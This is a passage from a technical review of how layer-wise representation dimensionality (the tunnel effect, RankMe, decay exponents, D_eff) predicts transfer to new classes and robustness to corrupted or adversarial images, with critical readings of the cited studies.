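To test the effect on new classes, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, OOD accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the numerical rank. ResNet-34 was more informative because its rank jumped at layer 29 instead of falling steadily, and OOD accuracy rose there too. When they removed the skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers, the jump in rank disappeared and OOD accuracy fell more severely.

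Accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, although its images come from ImageNet. This fits the explanation above, since discarding information that doesn't help separate the training classes should reduce accuracy least when the new classes are nearly the same.

Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer and made OOD accuracy start to drop at an earlier layer. ResNet-34's tunnel began at layer 9 when the network was trained on three or five of the CINIC-10 classes, and at layer 17 when it was trained on all ten. The change was much smaller for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, where the tunnel began at layer 8 with 30 classes and at layer 9 with all 100.

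In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which ruined its accuracy on the original five. They then tried to recover that accuracy by training a new readout on the extractor from the second round. The readout reached 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor, but only 56.1% with a tunnel in between. Much of the information about the original classes was evidently still present where the tunnel began.

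The information may still have been present in the tunnel despite the drop. The probes in the layer-by-layer experiments had no explicit penalty, but they trained for only 30 epochs, and short training can act much like a penalty by leaving low-variance directions largely unused. Longer training might have reduced the drop.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

CIFAR-10 is an unusual training set because its images are small and it has few classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 linear probes to find out how general the tunnel effect is. They trained 52 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They tested each network on eight other datasets, including collections of birds, aircraft and flowers.

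They measured the effect by OOD accuracy because locating the tunnel by ID accuracy can put its start too late. In one 17-layer VGG, the ID probe didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14, but OOD accuracy had been falling since layer 9. Their main measure, the share of OOD accuracy retained, is the probe's OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer divided by its OOD accuracy at the best layer. Of the 64 networks, 39 had a strong tunnel effect, retaining less than 80%, and four had a negligible one, retaining at least 95%.

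The table shows averages from their paired comparisons.

| Change | Share retained before | Share retained after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 for training | 35.8% | 73.4% |
| Random crops and flips added in training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| No pooling in the first two stages of a VGG | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| 17 layers instead of 11 in a VGG | 89.2% | 69.4% |

The number of classes had the largest effect. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Harun and colleagues also trained an 11-layer VGG on 10,000 ImageNet-100 images divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes, and more classes again weakened the tunnel effect considerably. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had relatively little effect.

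Higher resolution usually helped. With augmentation, the 17-layer VGG retained 66% at 32 × 32 pixels and 89% at 224 × 224. The high-resolution version also kept a higher numerical rank in its later layers. However, a small vision transformer trained without augmentation retained 95% at low resolution and only 64% at high resolution. Across all 64 networks, the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network mattered least of the variables examined.

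At full ImageNet scale, the effect is much weaker. Harun and colleagues tested eight widely used networks trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The four transformers and two ConvNeXts, a newer type of convolutional network, each retained more than 95% on average, while the two ResNet-50s retained 82% and 86%. Losses on some datasets were much larger. The ResNet-50 trained with labels retained 99.8% on STL-10 but only 37% on types of aircraft, where a probe on the penultimate layer reached 17% accuracy and one on the best layer about 46%.

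The result of bypassing the tunnel did not hold on a larger dataset. Harun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two halves of ImageNet-100 in turn and then tried to recover accuracy on the first half. At low resolution they reached 51.4% with the tunnel and 45.6% without it, and the tunnel also helped at high resolution. Later layers can evidently improve accuracy in ways that a linear probe on an earlier layer cannot match.

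### Softmax temperature

Comparing networks with different architectures or training data changes many things at once. In 2025, Masarczyk and colleagues varied a single setting, the temperature T of the softmax, which is the function that converts class scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(eₖ/T)

Here eᵢ is the score for class i. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 5 higher, its probability is 99.3% at T = 1 but only 51.2% at T = 100. A network trained at a high temperature must therefore produce much larger scores to lower its loss.

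The scores can grow because the layers amplify their inputs more strongly, or because the layers line up, so that the direction in which one layer's output varies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. At high temperatures, the layers lined up early in training, but only along a few directions. Amplification along these directions multiplies with depth. If each of eight layers amplifies one direction by a factor of 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first grows about 26-fold and the second only about doubles. The strongest directions soon dominate the spectrum, and the numerical rank falls.

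The low rank then limits further learning. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix product that includes the previous layer's activations, so its rank cannot exceed theirs. When the activations occupy few directions, each weight update does too.

A network can separate P classes with fewer than the P − 1 dimensions of neural collapse, and in principle two are enough. If the class directions lie at different angles around a circle, each class gets the highest score at its own angle, and large enough scores make predictions near-certain even when the angles differ only slightly.

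The initial size of the scores matters in the same way as the temperature, and it depends on the architecture and the starting weights. VGG-19 starts with far smaller scores than the ResNets, which may partly explain its long tunnel. But matching the initial scores of VGG-19 and ResNet-18 did not lead them to the same solution.

Raising the temperature for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet lowered the numerical rank of the class scores from 947 to 128. With CIFAR-100 as the new data, it also raised the share of OOD accuracy lost between the best layer and the final one from 5% to 22%. Judging by experiments at intermediate temperatures, with photographs of house numbers as the new data, rank is much less likely to determine how well the final layer transfers than this result alone suggests.

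| Network and training data | Temperature | Rank of class scores | OOD accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 | 8% |
| | 10 | 9 | 42% |
| | 100 | 9 | 49% |
| | 1,000 | 9 | 52% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 99 | 10% |
| | 10 | 99 | 30% |
| | 100 | 94 | 48% |
| | 200 | 57 | 43% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 74 | 69% |
| | 10 | 55 | 62% |
| | 50 | 46 | 68% |
| | 100 | 45 | 69% |

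On CIFAR-10, the loss of OOD accuracy rose from 8% to 52% while the rank stayed at 9. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's loss of OOD accuracy had reached 48% by the time its rank had fallen by only five, to 94, and it did not increase as the rank fell to 57. VGG-19's rank fell by more than a third with no clear change in OOD accuracy.

The choice of measure may partly explain why rank did not follow OOD accuracy more closely. The class scores have only as many dimensions as there are classes, so their rank cannot reflect the loss of additional dimensions in the penultimate layer. A participation ratio computed in that layer might have followed OOD accuracy better. Numerical rank also depends on how it is computed. Masarczyk and colleagues note that it is usually lower when computed from the covariance matrix than from the activations, and much lower before a layer's nonlinearity than after it. Their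 ranks from 2023 and 2025 are therefore not comparable.

### Intermediate layers in vision transformers

Large vision transformers retained most of their OOD accuracy in Harun and colleagues' tests, but their last layer isn't always the best one to use. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 90,000 probes to 15 vision transformers, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on 18 datasets. They probed the outputs of eight of the operations that each transformer layer performs in sequence.

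Using the best layer and operation instead of the final layer's output, the usual choice, improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The gain was larger on datasets where the final layer's output led to more errors (rank correlation 0.87), partly because easy datasets leave little room for improvement. For DINOv2 with 307 million parameters, the gain was 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a collection of simple sketches, and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where only one point was left to gain. For a supervised transformer of the same size, the gain was larger on Quickdraw than on CIFAR-10 in points (4.1 versus 1.2) but smaller as a share of the errors removed (7% versus 24%).

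A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that the shift itself matters. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption, such as motion blur and snow. As the corruption became more severe, the gain grew and the best layer moved earlier in the network. Limited room for improvement on clean images could explain why the gain grew, but not why the best layer moved.

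They also fine-tuned a model, continuing its training on new data. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers did best when the new data differed substantially from the original training data. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. The last layers thus seem to specialise in whatever data the network was trained on most recently.

These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location using test accuracy. The final layer was still the best layer more often than any other. Changing the layer alone recovered only 32% of the available gain on average, while staying in the final layer and using the activations inside its feedforward part recovered 42%. There are usually more of these activations than layer outputs, so the probe has more features.

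Loss of within-class variation cannot fully explain why intermediate layers do better than the final one. Odonnat and colleagues found that an intermediate layer did better in all nine language models they tested, even though language models learn mainly to predict text rather than assign class labels.

### From layers to networks

A measure that correlates with OOD accuracy across the layers of one network may still fail to predict which of two networks is more accurate. Suppose the numerical rank of network A falls from 200 to 100 to 50 over its last three layers, while its OOD accuracy falls from 60% to 55% to 50%. In network B, the rank falls from 100 to 50 to 25, and the accuracy from 70% to 65% to 60%. Within each network, higher rank goes with higher accuracy. But in the last layer, A has twice the rank of B, and its accuracy is 10 points lower.

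Many properties besides rank change with depth. From one layer to the next, the number of activations may change, each activation may respond to a larger part of the image, and pooling may remove spatial detail. The features also become more specific to the training labels. Any of these changes could lower both rank and OOD accuracy without the drop in rank causing the drop in accuracy. Even the matching jumps in ResNet-34 occurred at the end of a stage, next to a change in the number of channels.

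The share of accuracy retained has a similar limitation, because it compares each network only with itself. In Harun and colleagues' experiments without augmentation, a small transformer trained on 32 × 32 images retained 95% of its best OOD accuracy, but its penultimate layer averaged 32% accuracy on the eight datasets. An 11-layer VGG trained on 224 × 224 images retained 86% and averaged 42%. The transformer lost less accuracy in its later layers mainly because its best layer was less accurate.

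## Predicting transfer to new classes from training-distribution data

Chou and colleagues compared whole networks instead of the layers of one network. They looked for markers (numbers computed only from training-distribution data) that predict how well a linear probe on a network's penultimate layer classifies images from new classes. The outcome they predict is therefore OOD accuracy, not the accuracy gap.

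### Networks that look alike on familiar data

They trained ResNets, VGGs, a MobileNet, an EfficientNet and a DenseNet from scratch on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they combined four learning rates, four weight decay strengths and three random seeds, giving a grid of 48 networks. They ran this grid with both SGD and AdamW for most architectures. Every network exceeded 99% training accuracy and reached between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then trained a probe for each network on CIFAR-100 or on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's size.

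Chou and colleagues computed seven markers on CIFAR-10 test images and correlated each with the probe's accuracy within each combination of architecture, optimiser and new dataset. The table summarises the 16 correlations they report for each marker. D_eff is the number of directions in which the points that matter for separating a class vary. Utility approaches 0 when classes shrink more than separation requires.

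| Marker | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_eff | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio, per class | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within classes | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank, per class | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| NC1 (higher means less collapse) | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| ID test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

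Higher dimensionality correlated with better transfer in all 16 settings, whether it was measured by D_eff, participation ratio or numerical rank. The participation ratio did almost as well as D_eff in 14 settings, where their correlations differed by at most 0.18. In the other two, VGG-19 and EfficientNet trained with AdamW, its correlations were 0.24 and 0.20, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for D_eff. The more complex calculation behind D_eff seems to make the correlation more consistent across settings rather than much stronger in most of them.

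The average distance between members of a class also predicted transfer fairly well. This distance measures the size of a class, so some of the signal may come from how much the classes have shrunk rather than how many directions they occupy.

ID accuracy sometimes correlated strongly with probe accuracy, but the sign of the correlation varied. For VGG-19 trained with SGD the correlation was −0.96, slightly stronger than D_eff's 0.94, so networks with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 trained with AdamW it was +0.76. The correlation was positive in all five AdamW settings and negative in nine of the eleven SGD settings. ID accuracy fails as a marker mainly because the sign of its correlation can't be predicted in advance, whereas D_eff's correlation was always positive.

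How much D_eff improves predictions beyond ID accuracy also varies. For VGG-19 with SGD, one of the two measures has a correlation of −0.96 with probe accuracy and the other 0.94, so their correlation with each other must be −0.81 or stronger, and they carry much the same information. For ResNet-18 with SGD, ID accuracy explains only 3% of the variance in probe accuracy, while D_eff explains 64%.

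The very small p-values for these correlations overstate the certainty, because the 48 networks in each setting come from only 16 distinct training configurations with three random seeds each, and networks that differ only in their seed are not independent evidence. The learning rate and weight decay may also affect dimensionality and transfer separately. For example, weight decay could lower D_eff and also hurt transfer by removing useful features, even if the number of dimensions itself has no effect on transfer.

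The relationship also cannot hold for all networks, because randomly initialised networks have very high-dimensional class manifolds but transfer badly. Chou and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to trained networks with comparable ID accuracy, where they interpret low D_eff and utility as overspecialisation.

### Two sets of weights for each architecture

Their second experiment used pretrained networks. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for many of its ImageNet classifiers, and v2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues took 20 such architectures and measured D_eff and utility on ImageNet validation images. They then trained probes on nine other datasets: pets, flowers, food, wild plants and animals, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

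The rule compares two sets of weights and predicts better transfer for the set with both higher D_eff and higher utility, provided each difference exceeds the sum of the two standard errors. Otherwise it makes no prediction. For one RegNet, a type of convolutional network, the v1 weights had a higher D_eff than v2 (11.35 against 9.19) but lower ImageNet accuracy (77.0% against 79.7%). The rule favored v1, which did better on eight of the nine datasets, including cars (54.0% against 40.5%) and aircraft (40.4% against 23.0%).

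Chou and colleagues report that the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, while ID accuracy was right in 37%. The two percentages do not cover the same comparisons. The figure for ID accuracy, 37.22%, equals 67 of 180, so it apparently covers all 20 architectures. On the 126 comparisons behind the 73%, ID accuracy was right in only 40. Those 126 comparisons also leave out one of the 15 architectures for which the rule gave a verdict, a ResNeXt that Chou and colleagues show on a conference poster. The rule was right for the ResNeXt on five of nine datasets, which brings the total to 97 of 135, or 72%.

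A more serious problem is that the rule chose v1 for every architecture but one, so always choosing v1 without measuring anything would have done nearly as well.

| Architectures | Comparisons | Rule correct | Always choosing v1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight RegNets | 72 | 58 | 58 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| WideResNet-50 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
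| Total | 126 | 92 | 85 |

The fair comparison is therefore 73% against 67%, and the whole difference comes from a single architecture. Chou and colleagues also tried NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and within-class distance, alone and in pairs, and got between 62% and 76% of predictions right. They note that all of these are far above the 37% for ID accuracy, but ID accuracy always favors v2, so the baseline of always choosing v1 would be right in about 63% of all 180 comparisons. The weakest markers did no better than that, although each marker makes predictions for a somewhat different set of architectures.

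### The training recipe as a rival explanation

The v2 weights come from newer training recipes, which often include stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 1. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) found that several such losses raise ImageNet accuracy but produce features that transfer substantially worse when frozen. This change in loss could explain why the v1 weights usually transfer better, regardless of dimensionality.

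The recipe might also harm transfer by reducing dimensionality, in which case D_eff would be a real sign of the harm. All the losses that improved ImageNet accuracy in that study increased the separation between classes in the penultimate layer, and D_eff was lower in v2 for 13 of the 14 architectures in the table. Comparing the v1 and v2 weights cannot settle this, because they differ in too many ways at once. The CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence because, within each setting, its networks differ only in learning rate, weight decay and seed.

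WideResNet-50 is the most informative of the pretrained networks. Its v2 weights have a higher D_eff than its v1 weights (10.59 against 9.19) and transferred better on eight of the nine datasets. A rule that always favored the v1 release would have been wrong on those eight, but one architecture is very little evidence.

Larger differences in D_eff did not bring larger differences in accuracy, although one might also expect them to if dimensionality drove transfer. The two versions of ResNet-152 differ in D_eff by only 0.34, yet v1 is 12.3 points better on aircraft. For MobileNet, the difference in D_eff is 3.01 and the advantage on aircraft is 6.7 points.

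The vision transformers fit the rule worst. The rule held on seven of nine datasets for the smallest, four for the middle one and one for the largest. The middle one had the largest difference in D_eff of any architecture, 9.56 for v1 and 6.49 for v2, yet v2 did better on five datasets. Unlike the other architectures' weights, both versions start from a network trained on photographs with hashtags. v1 leaves that network unchanged and adds an ImageNet readout, while v2 continues to train the whole network on ImageNet. ImageNet is therefore not really the training distribution of the v1 representation, and the comparison is between a general network and a fine-tuned one.

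D_eff is not useful for comparing different architectures. MobileNet's v1 weights have the highest D_eff in the experiment, 13.07, but reach 53% on cars, while the largest transformer's v1 weights have a D_eff of 9.89 and reach 85%.

### Where the difference shows

The benefit of following the rule varied widely between datasets. For the ten convolutional networks in the table where the rule chose v1, the v1 weights were on average 13.8 points better on aircraft but 0.5 points worse on pets. ImageNet has many dog breeds but far fewer aircraft classes, so features that separate its classes probably work for pets too. This matches the tunnel effect, where accuracy fell least on the new dataset whose classes were nearly the same as the training classes. Choosing well can therefore help much more than the count of wins (73% of comparisons) suggests, at least for tasks far from the training data.

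The benefit applies to frozen networks. When Chou and colleagues continued training all the weights on flowers and on cars, v1 and v2 ended at similar accuracies after 50 epochs, though v1 sometimes learned faster at first. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* likewise found that the choice of loss gave no benefit after full fine-tuning.

### Corrupted images

The pattern did not extend to corrupted images of familiar classes. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks, with the original readouts, on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of the test images. ID test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on these images, though not in every case, and the relation between accuracy and geometry varied with the type of corruption. Their detailed results cover six of the 19 corruptions and only networks trained with SGD.

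Spare dimensions plausibly help with new classes because a new probe can put weight on directions that the original readout ignored. They don't help a readout that stays fixed, and corruption may even push the representation along directions to which that readout does respond.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) ranks measures by how well they select networks on one set of altered CIFAR-10 images, then applies the ranking to a second set with different alterations. With the accuracy gap as the outcome, this method selected better networks than chance did, but it did not consistently beat reference measures computed on clean images. Different shifts can therefore favour different predictors, even when the classes stay the same.

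### Decay exponents in self-supervised networks

Several earlier predictors need no labels. They are used mainly for self-supervised networks, which typically learn by giving similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. This training can fail by squeezing all representations into a few directions, and one can't reliably detect this from the training loss. Studies of these predictors measure linear-probe accuracy, often on new datasets, so they concern transfer. None measures how much accuracy a network loses under a shift.

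Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the best representations have a decay exponent α close to 1. They support this with two theorems about a linear readout trained by gradient descent. The readout learns along each principal direction at a speed proportional to that direction's variance, so the direction with the least variance determines the training time. If the n-th eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−α), training time on N examples grows as N^α. With 1,000 examples, raising α from 1 to 2 makes training about a thousand times as long.

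The other theorem limits α from below. It gives an upper bound on test error that grows with the share of variance beyond some cutoff in the spectrum. With 1,000 eigenvalues and a cutoff at the hundredth, that share is 90% for α = 0, 31% for α = 1 and 0.6% for α = 2. The bound is therefore loosest for a flat spectrum, though the error itself may not be highest there. Together the theorems suggest that α should be neither very small nor very large, but they do not show that it should be 1. The value of 1 comes from a separate result about linear regression in infinitely many dimensions and from recordings of the visual cortex.

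Agrawal and colleagues trained probes on intermediate layers of nine ImageNet networks. On STL-10, the correlation between probe accuracy and α had a magnitude of 0.92, both among layers with α above 1 and among those with α below 1. But deeper layers had both an α closer to 1 and better accuracy, so depth alone could produce this correlation.

A second experiment compared networks trained separately with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that also penalises correlations between activations. The networks differed in the strength of that penalty, the learning rate and the size of their final part. Across these networks, α tracked probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 better than the training loss did. Computing α on ImageNet took about 4 minutes, compared with 58 for a probe. However, the full selection procedure still needs labels, because it trains probes on some of the networks to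 narrow the acceptable range of α.

They call a suitable α necessary but not sufficient, because shuffling the representation vectors among the pictures would leave the spectrum unchanged, but no readout could then recover the labels.

### Effective rank in self-supervised networks

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) instead uses effective rank, computed from the singular values of the projector's output. The projector is a small network that sits on top of the main one during self-supervised training and is discarded afterwards.

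The argument starts from the ordinary rank. The rank of a linear readout's outputs can exceed that of its inputs by at most one, because of the constant term. If a task's label matrix has a higher rank than the outputs can have, some squared error is unavoidable. This limit applies to squared error, not accuracy, and stops mattering once the rank of the inputs exceeds the number of classes.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five self-supervised methods and evaluated them on ImageNet and ten other datasets, including satellite images, indoor and outdoor scenes, and more than 8,000 species of plants and animals. Among networks trained with the same method, those with higher effective rank generally gave more accurate probes. High rank was necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. When classifying cars by model, for example, the best network trained with VICReg, one of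 the five methods, did not have the highest rank. They advise against using rank to compare networks trained with different methods.

Unlike α-ReQ, RankMe needs no images from the new task. The rank of a network's projector outputs on ImageNet correlated at more than 0.99 with the rank on other datasets, so the training data were enough to order the networks.

Training settings chosen by RankMe performed within half a percentage point, on average, of those chosen by labelled ImageNet accuracy. Garrido and colleagues also compared RankMe with α-ReQ in nine searches, each varying one setting, by training probes on the projector's outputs. Averaged over the new datasets, α-ReQ's choice was as good as RankMe's or slightly better in seven searches, but 7.3 and 8.0 points worse in the other two. In the search over temperature in the SimCLR method, both label-free measures selected networks that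 transferred about two points better than the choice based on ImageNet labels.

### A test on 260 networks

Public repositories usually omit the projector, so anyone choosing among published networks has to compute these measures on the main network's output. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) did this for 260 vision networks in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. Of these networks, 209 were trained with labels, 32 without labels and 19 with a mixture of the two. They correlated each measure with probe accuracy on six datasets, including ImageNet, on which most of the networks had trained.

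Across all the networks, RankMe's correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. Within a single type of architecture it was much stronger, up to 0.94, and statistically significant in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. Width may explain these stronger correlations, because a network with more activations in its last layer can have a higher effective rank, and wider networks are often larger and more accurate.

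Dividing RankMe by width left a significant positive correlation in only one of the 24 combinations and produced a significant negative one in eight. For RegNets, the correlation on satellite images went from 0.80 to −0.83. Division probably overcorrects. When the eigenvalues fall steadily, effective rank grows more slowly than width, so a wider network gets a lower ratio for the same rate of decay. Still, much of RankMe's apparent success within architectures could come from width. Chou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing networks of identical architecture.

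There was less support for the claim that accuracy peaks at α = 1. If it did, accuracy should rise with α among networks whose α is below 1. Arputharaj and colleagues found that it fell instead on the three datasets where they report this comparison, with correlations of −0.54, −0.35 and −0.32. They also found that estimates of α were sensitive to the choice of fitting range.

The training objective also mattered. For self-supervised networks, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue correlated with accuracy on all six datasets, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.89. For networks trained with labels, the correlation was significant on only three datasets, and negative on one of those. A rule derived from self-supervised networks may therefore not hold for ordinary classifiers.

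Low intrinsic dimension, as estimated by TwoNN, was the most consistent predictor of accuracy. Intrinsic dimension correlated negatively with accuracy on all six datasets, from −0.18 on places to −0.76 on flowers, and the correlation remained significant on five after adjustment for the number of parameters. This is compatible with the results in favour of high effective dimensionality, which is a different quantity. Whether the evidence favours low- or high-dimensional representations for transfer therefore depends on the measure. Neither result adjusts for the networks' accuracy on their training task, so either measure may simply identify better networks.

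### Classifiers and their accuracy

Yadav's study of 52 ImageNet classifiers has the same limitation because its outcome is accuracy, not robustness. The measure is the participation ratio of the last representation, pooled over 2,000 images. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.67 with ImageNet images and 0.75, the figure mentioned earlier, with CIFAR-10 images. A test of robustness would require predicting how well a network keeps its accuracy when the data change, and using images from another dataset does not do this.

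Yadav also tried to show that the relationship is causal by altering the penultimate activations of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise raised the participation ratio of a ResNet-18 from 9.8 to 167 and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Keeping only the nine strongest of 512 principal components lowered the participation ratio to 8.1 and accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Yadav describes this as causality in both directions, but the results conflict with the original correlation. Among the 52 classifiers, more dimensions went with higher accuracy, but in the interventions, adding dimensions lowered accuracy and removing them hardly changed it. Besides changing the spectrum, noise obscures information that the readout needs. The pooled correlation of −0.94 between added dimensions and lost accuracy includes a DenseNet that lost 75.7 points at a noise level where two ResNets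 lost less than 2.

Yadav does not stress the more interesting result, which is that all three networks kept their accuracy when reduced to nine components and lost two to three points with eight. Nine is the number of dimensions that ten fully collapsed classes occupy. The other 503 directions of the ResNet-18 were almost irrelevant for the training classes. The experiment measured accuracy only on CIFAR-10, so it does not show whether those directions would have helped a probe on new classes, which is what matters for transfer.

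The sign of the correlation reversed for text. Yadav fine-tuned eight text encoders to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The participation ratio ranged from 1.27 in the most accurate encoder to 4.43 in the least accurate, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.96. Two fully collapsed classes have a participation ratio of 1, so the most accurate encoders were probably those closest to collapse. For 15 text-generating models, Yadav did not use accuracy. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between the last layer's participation ratio and the logarithm of its ratio to the first layer's. Both quantities depend on the last layer's value, so some correlation would be expected even if neither were related to performance.

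## Spectral decay and robustness to corrupted and adversarial images

Corruptions and adversarial perturbations change the image but not the classes or the readout, so a robust network gives nearly the same output for a slightly altered image. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, the manifold dimension that predicted transfer to new classes did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted images. Research on small perturbations has mostly used the decay exponent α instead, an idea from neuroscience.

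### Why a slow tail separates nearby inputs

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing images. The n-th eigenvalue of the neurons' covariance matrix fell roughly as 1/n, so α was close to 1. This decay persisted when the mice saw whitened images, so it did not simply come from the power-law spectrum of natural images.

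To explain this value, Stringer and colleagues proved a theorem about smooth codes. A code is smooth, or differentiable, if a small change in the image always produces a proportionally small change in the neural response. Suppose the images vary in d independent ways. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the eigenvalues of a smooth code must then fall faster than n^(−α) with

α = 1 + 2/d

This critical value is 3 for d = 1 and 1.25 for d = 8, and it approaches 1 for natural images, which vary along very many dimensions. As the theorem predicts, the measured exponent was larger when the mice saw lower-dimensional image sets.

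Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, analyse a code simple enough to work through by hand. Its only input is an angle θ, such as the orientation of a line. The neurons come in pairs, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with activities

n^(−α/2) cos(nθ) and n^(−α/2) sin(nθ)

Pair n goes through n cycles while θ goes through one, so pairs with a higher n respond to finer detail. Their variance is proportional to n^(−α), so a slow decay means that fine detail accounts for much of the variance. If θ changes slightly, pair n moves by n · n^(−α/2) per unit of change. The squared sensitivity of the whole code is therefore

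S = Σ n²·n^(−α) = Σ n^(2−α)

This sum is finite only if α is greater than 3, the critical value for d = 1.

With α = 4, changing θ by 0.01 radians moves the representation by 0.013, and a change 100 times smaller moves it 100 times less. With α = 2, changing θ by 0.01 radians moves the representation by 0.18, and a change 100 times smaller moves it by 0.018, only ten times less. However close two inputs are, some neurons respond to detail fine enough to distinguish them, and when the spectrum decays slowly, these neurons have enough variance to push the two representations much further apart than the inputs.

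Inputs that vary along more dimensions (larger d) have a greater number of coarse features, so the n-th component is coarser. Its frequency grows only as n^(1/d), so the sum becomes Σ n^(2/d − α), which converges under the general condition α > 1 + 2/d.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2025) used more accurate estimation methods and found that a broken power law, with one exponent for the early eigenvalues and another for the late ones, fits the mouse data better than the 1/n decay reported earlier. The late eigenvalues fall faster than earlier work suggested. This is still compatible with a smooth code, since the theorem concerns the late eigenvalues, but it weakens the claim that they decay only just fast enough for the mouse code to be smooth.

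### What a steep spectrum does not guarantee

A steep spectrum is necessary for a code to be smooth, but it does not guarantee smoothness or robustness. For example, two neurons with activities cos θ and sin θ have the same two eigenvalues as two neurons with activities cos 50θ and sin 50θ, but a small change in θ moves the second representation 50 times as far. No measure computed from the spectrum alone can detect this difference.

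The theorem also implies little about any particular network, because every finite network with smooth activation functions is differentiable. A slowly decaying tail then means only that sensitivity keeps growing as the network gets wider. In the example with α = 2, the squared sensitivity S equals the number of pairs.

Even an extremely sensitive code need not mislead a good decoder. Tatsukawa and Teramae measure this with the Fisher information, whose inverse is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate of θ can have. If σ₁ is the noise in the input and σ₀ the noise in each neuron, it is

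I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁²S)

As S grows without limit, the information I approaches 1/σ₁². With both kinds of noise at 0.01, the information is 10,000 for every α up to 3 but only about 6,200 for the smoother code with α = 4. In simulations, removing the neurons for fine detail left decoding accurate until only a few coarse neurons remained. Removing the coarse neurons first made decoding deteriorate much sooner.

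A decoder can therefore be accurate even when the spectrum's tail decays slowly, if it relies on the coarse directions. This result concerns random noise, though, and an attacker does not choose perturbations at random.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

A linear probe trained without a penalty on its weights can have large weights on low-variance directions. These weights hardly affect its output on familiar inputs, but they make it sensitive to shifts, which attackers can exploit. If the probe has weights wᵢ along the principal directions, a perturbation of length ε in the representation can change its score by as much as ε√(Σwᵢ²), whatever the variances along those directions.

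For example, suppose the two directions have variances of 4 and 0.01, and ε is 0.5. With a weight of 1 on the high-variance direction and 0 on the other, the score's standard deviation is 2, and an attacker can shift the score by 0.5, or 25% of the standard deviation. If both weights are 1, the standard deviation is still about 2, but the attacker can shift the score by 0.71, or 35% of the standard deviation.

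*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear classifiers whose inputs have a power-law spectrum. When total variance is fixed, a steeper spectrum makes successful attacks less likely for classifiers equally aligned with the true rule. At a given steepness, classifiers are more vulnerable if the weight not aligned with the true rule falls on low-variance directions rather than higher-variance ones. The example places the true rule along the direction with the most variance, the most favourable case for a steep spectrum.

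Random noise changes a network's score much less than an attack of the same length because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel, as with independent shifts of nuisance features. The change is smaller by a factor of √D in D dimensions, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Measuring average performance under random noise can therefore make a network look safe when a chosen perturbation would easily fool it.

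### Imposing a 1/n spectrum

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested whether the spectrum found in mice makes artificial networks more robust. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a penalty that pushes a layer's spectrum towards 1/n. For a layer with N activations, the penalty is

(β/N) Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)]

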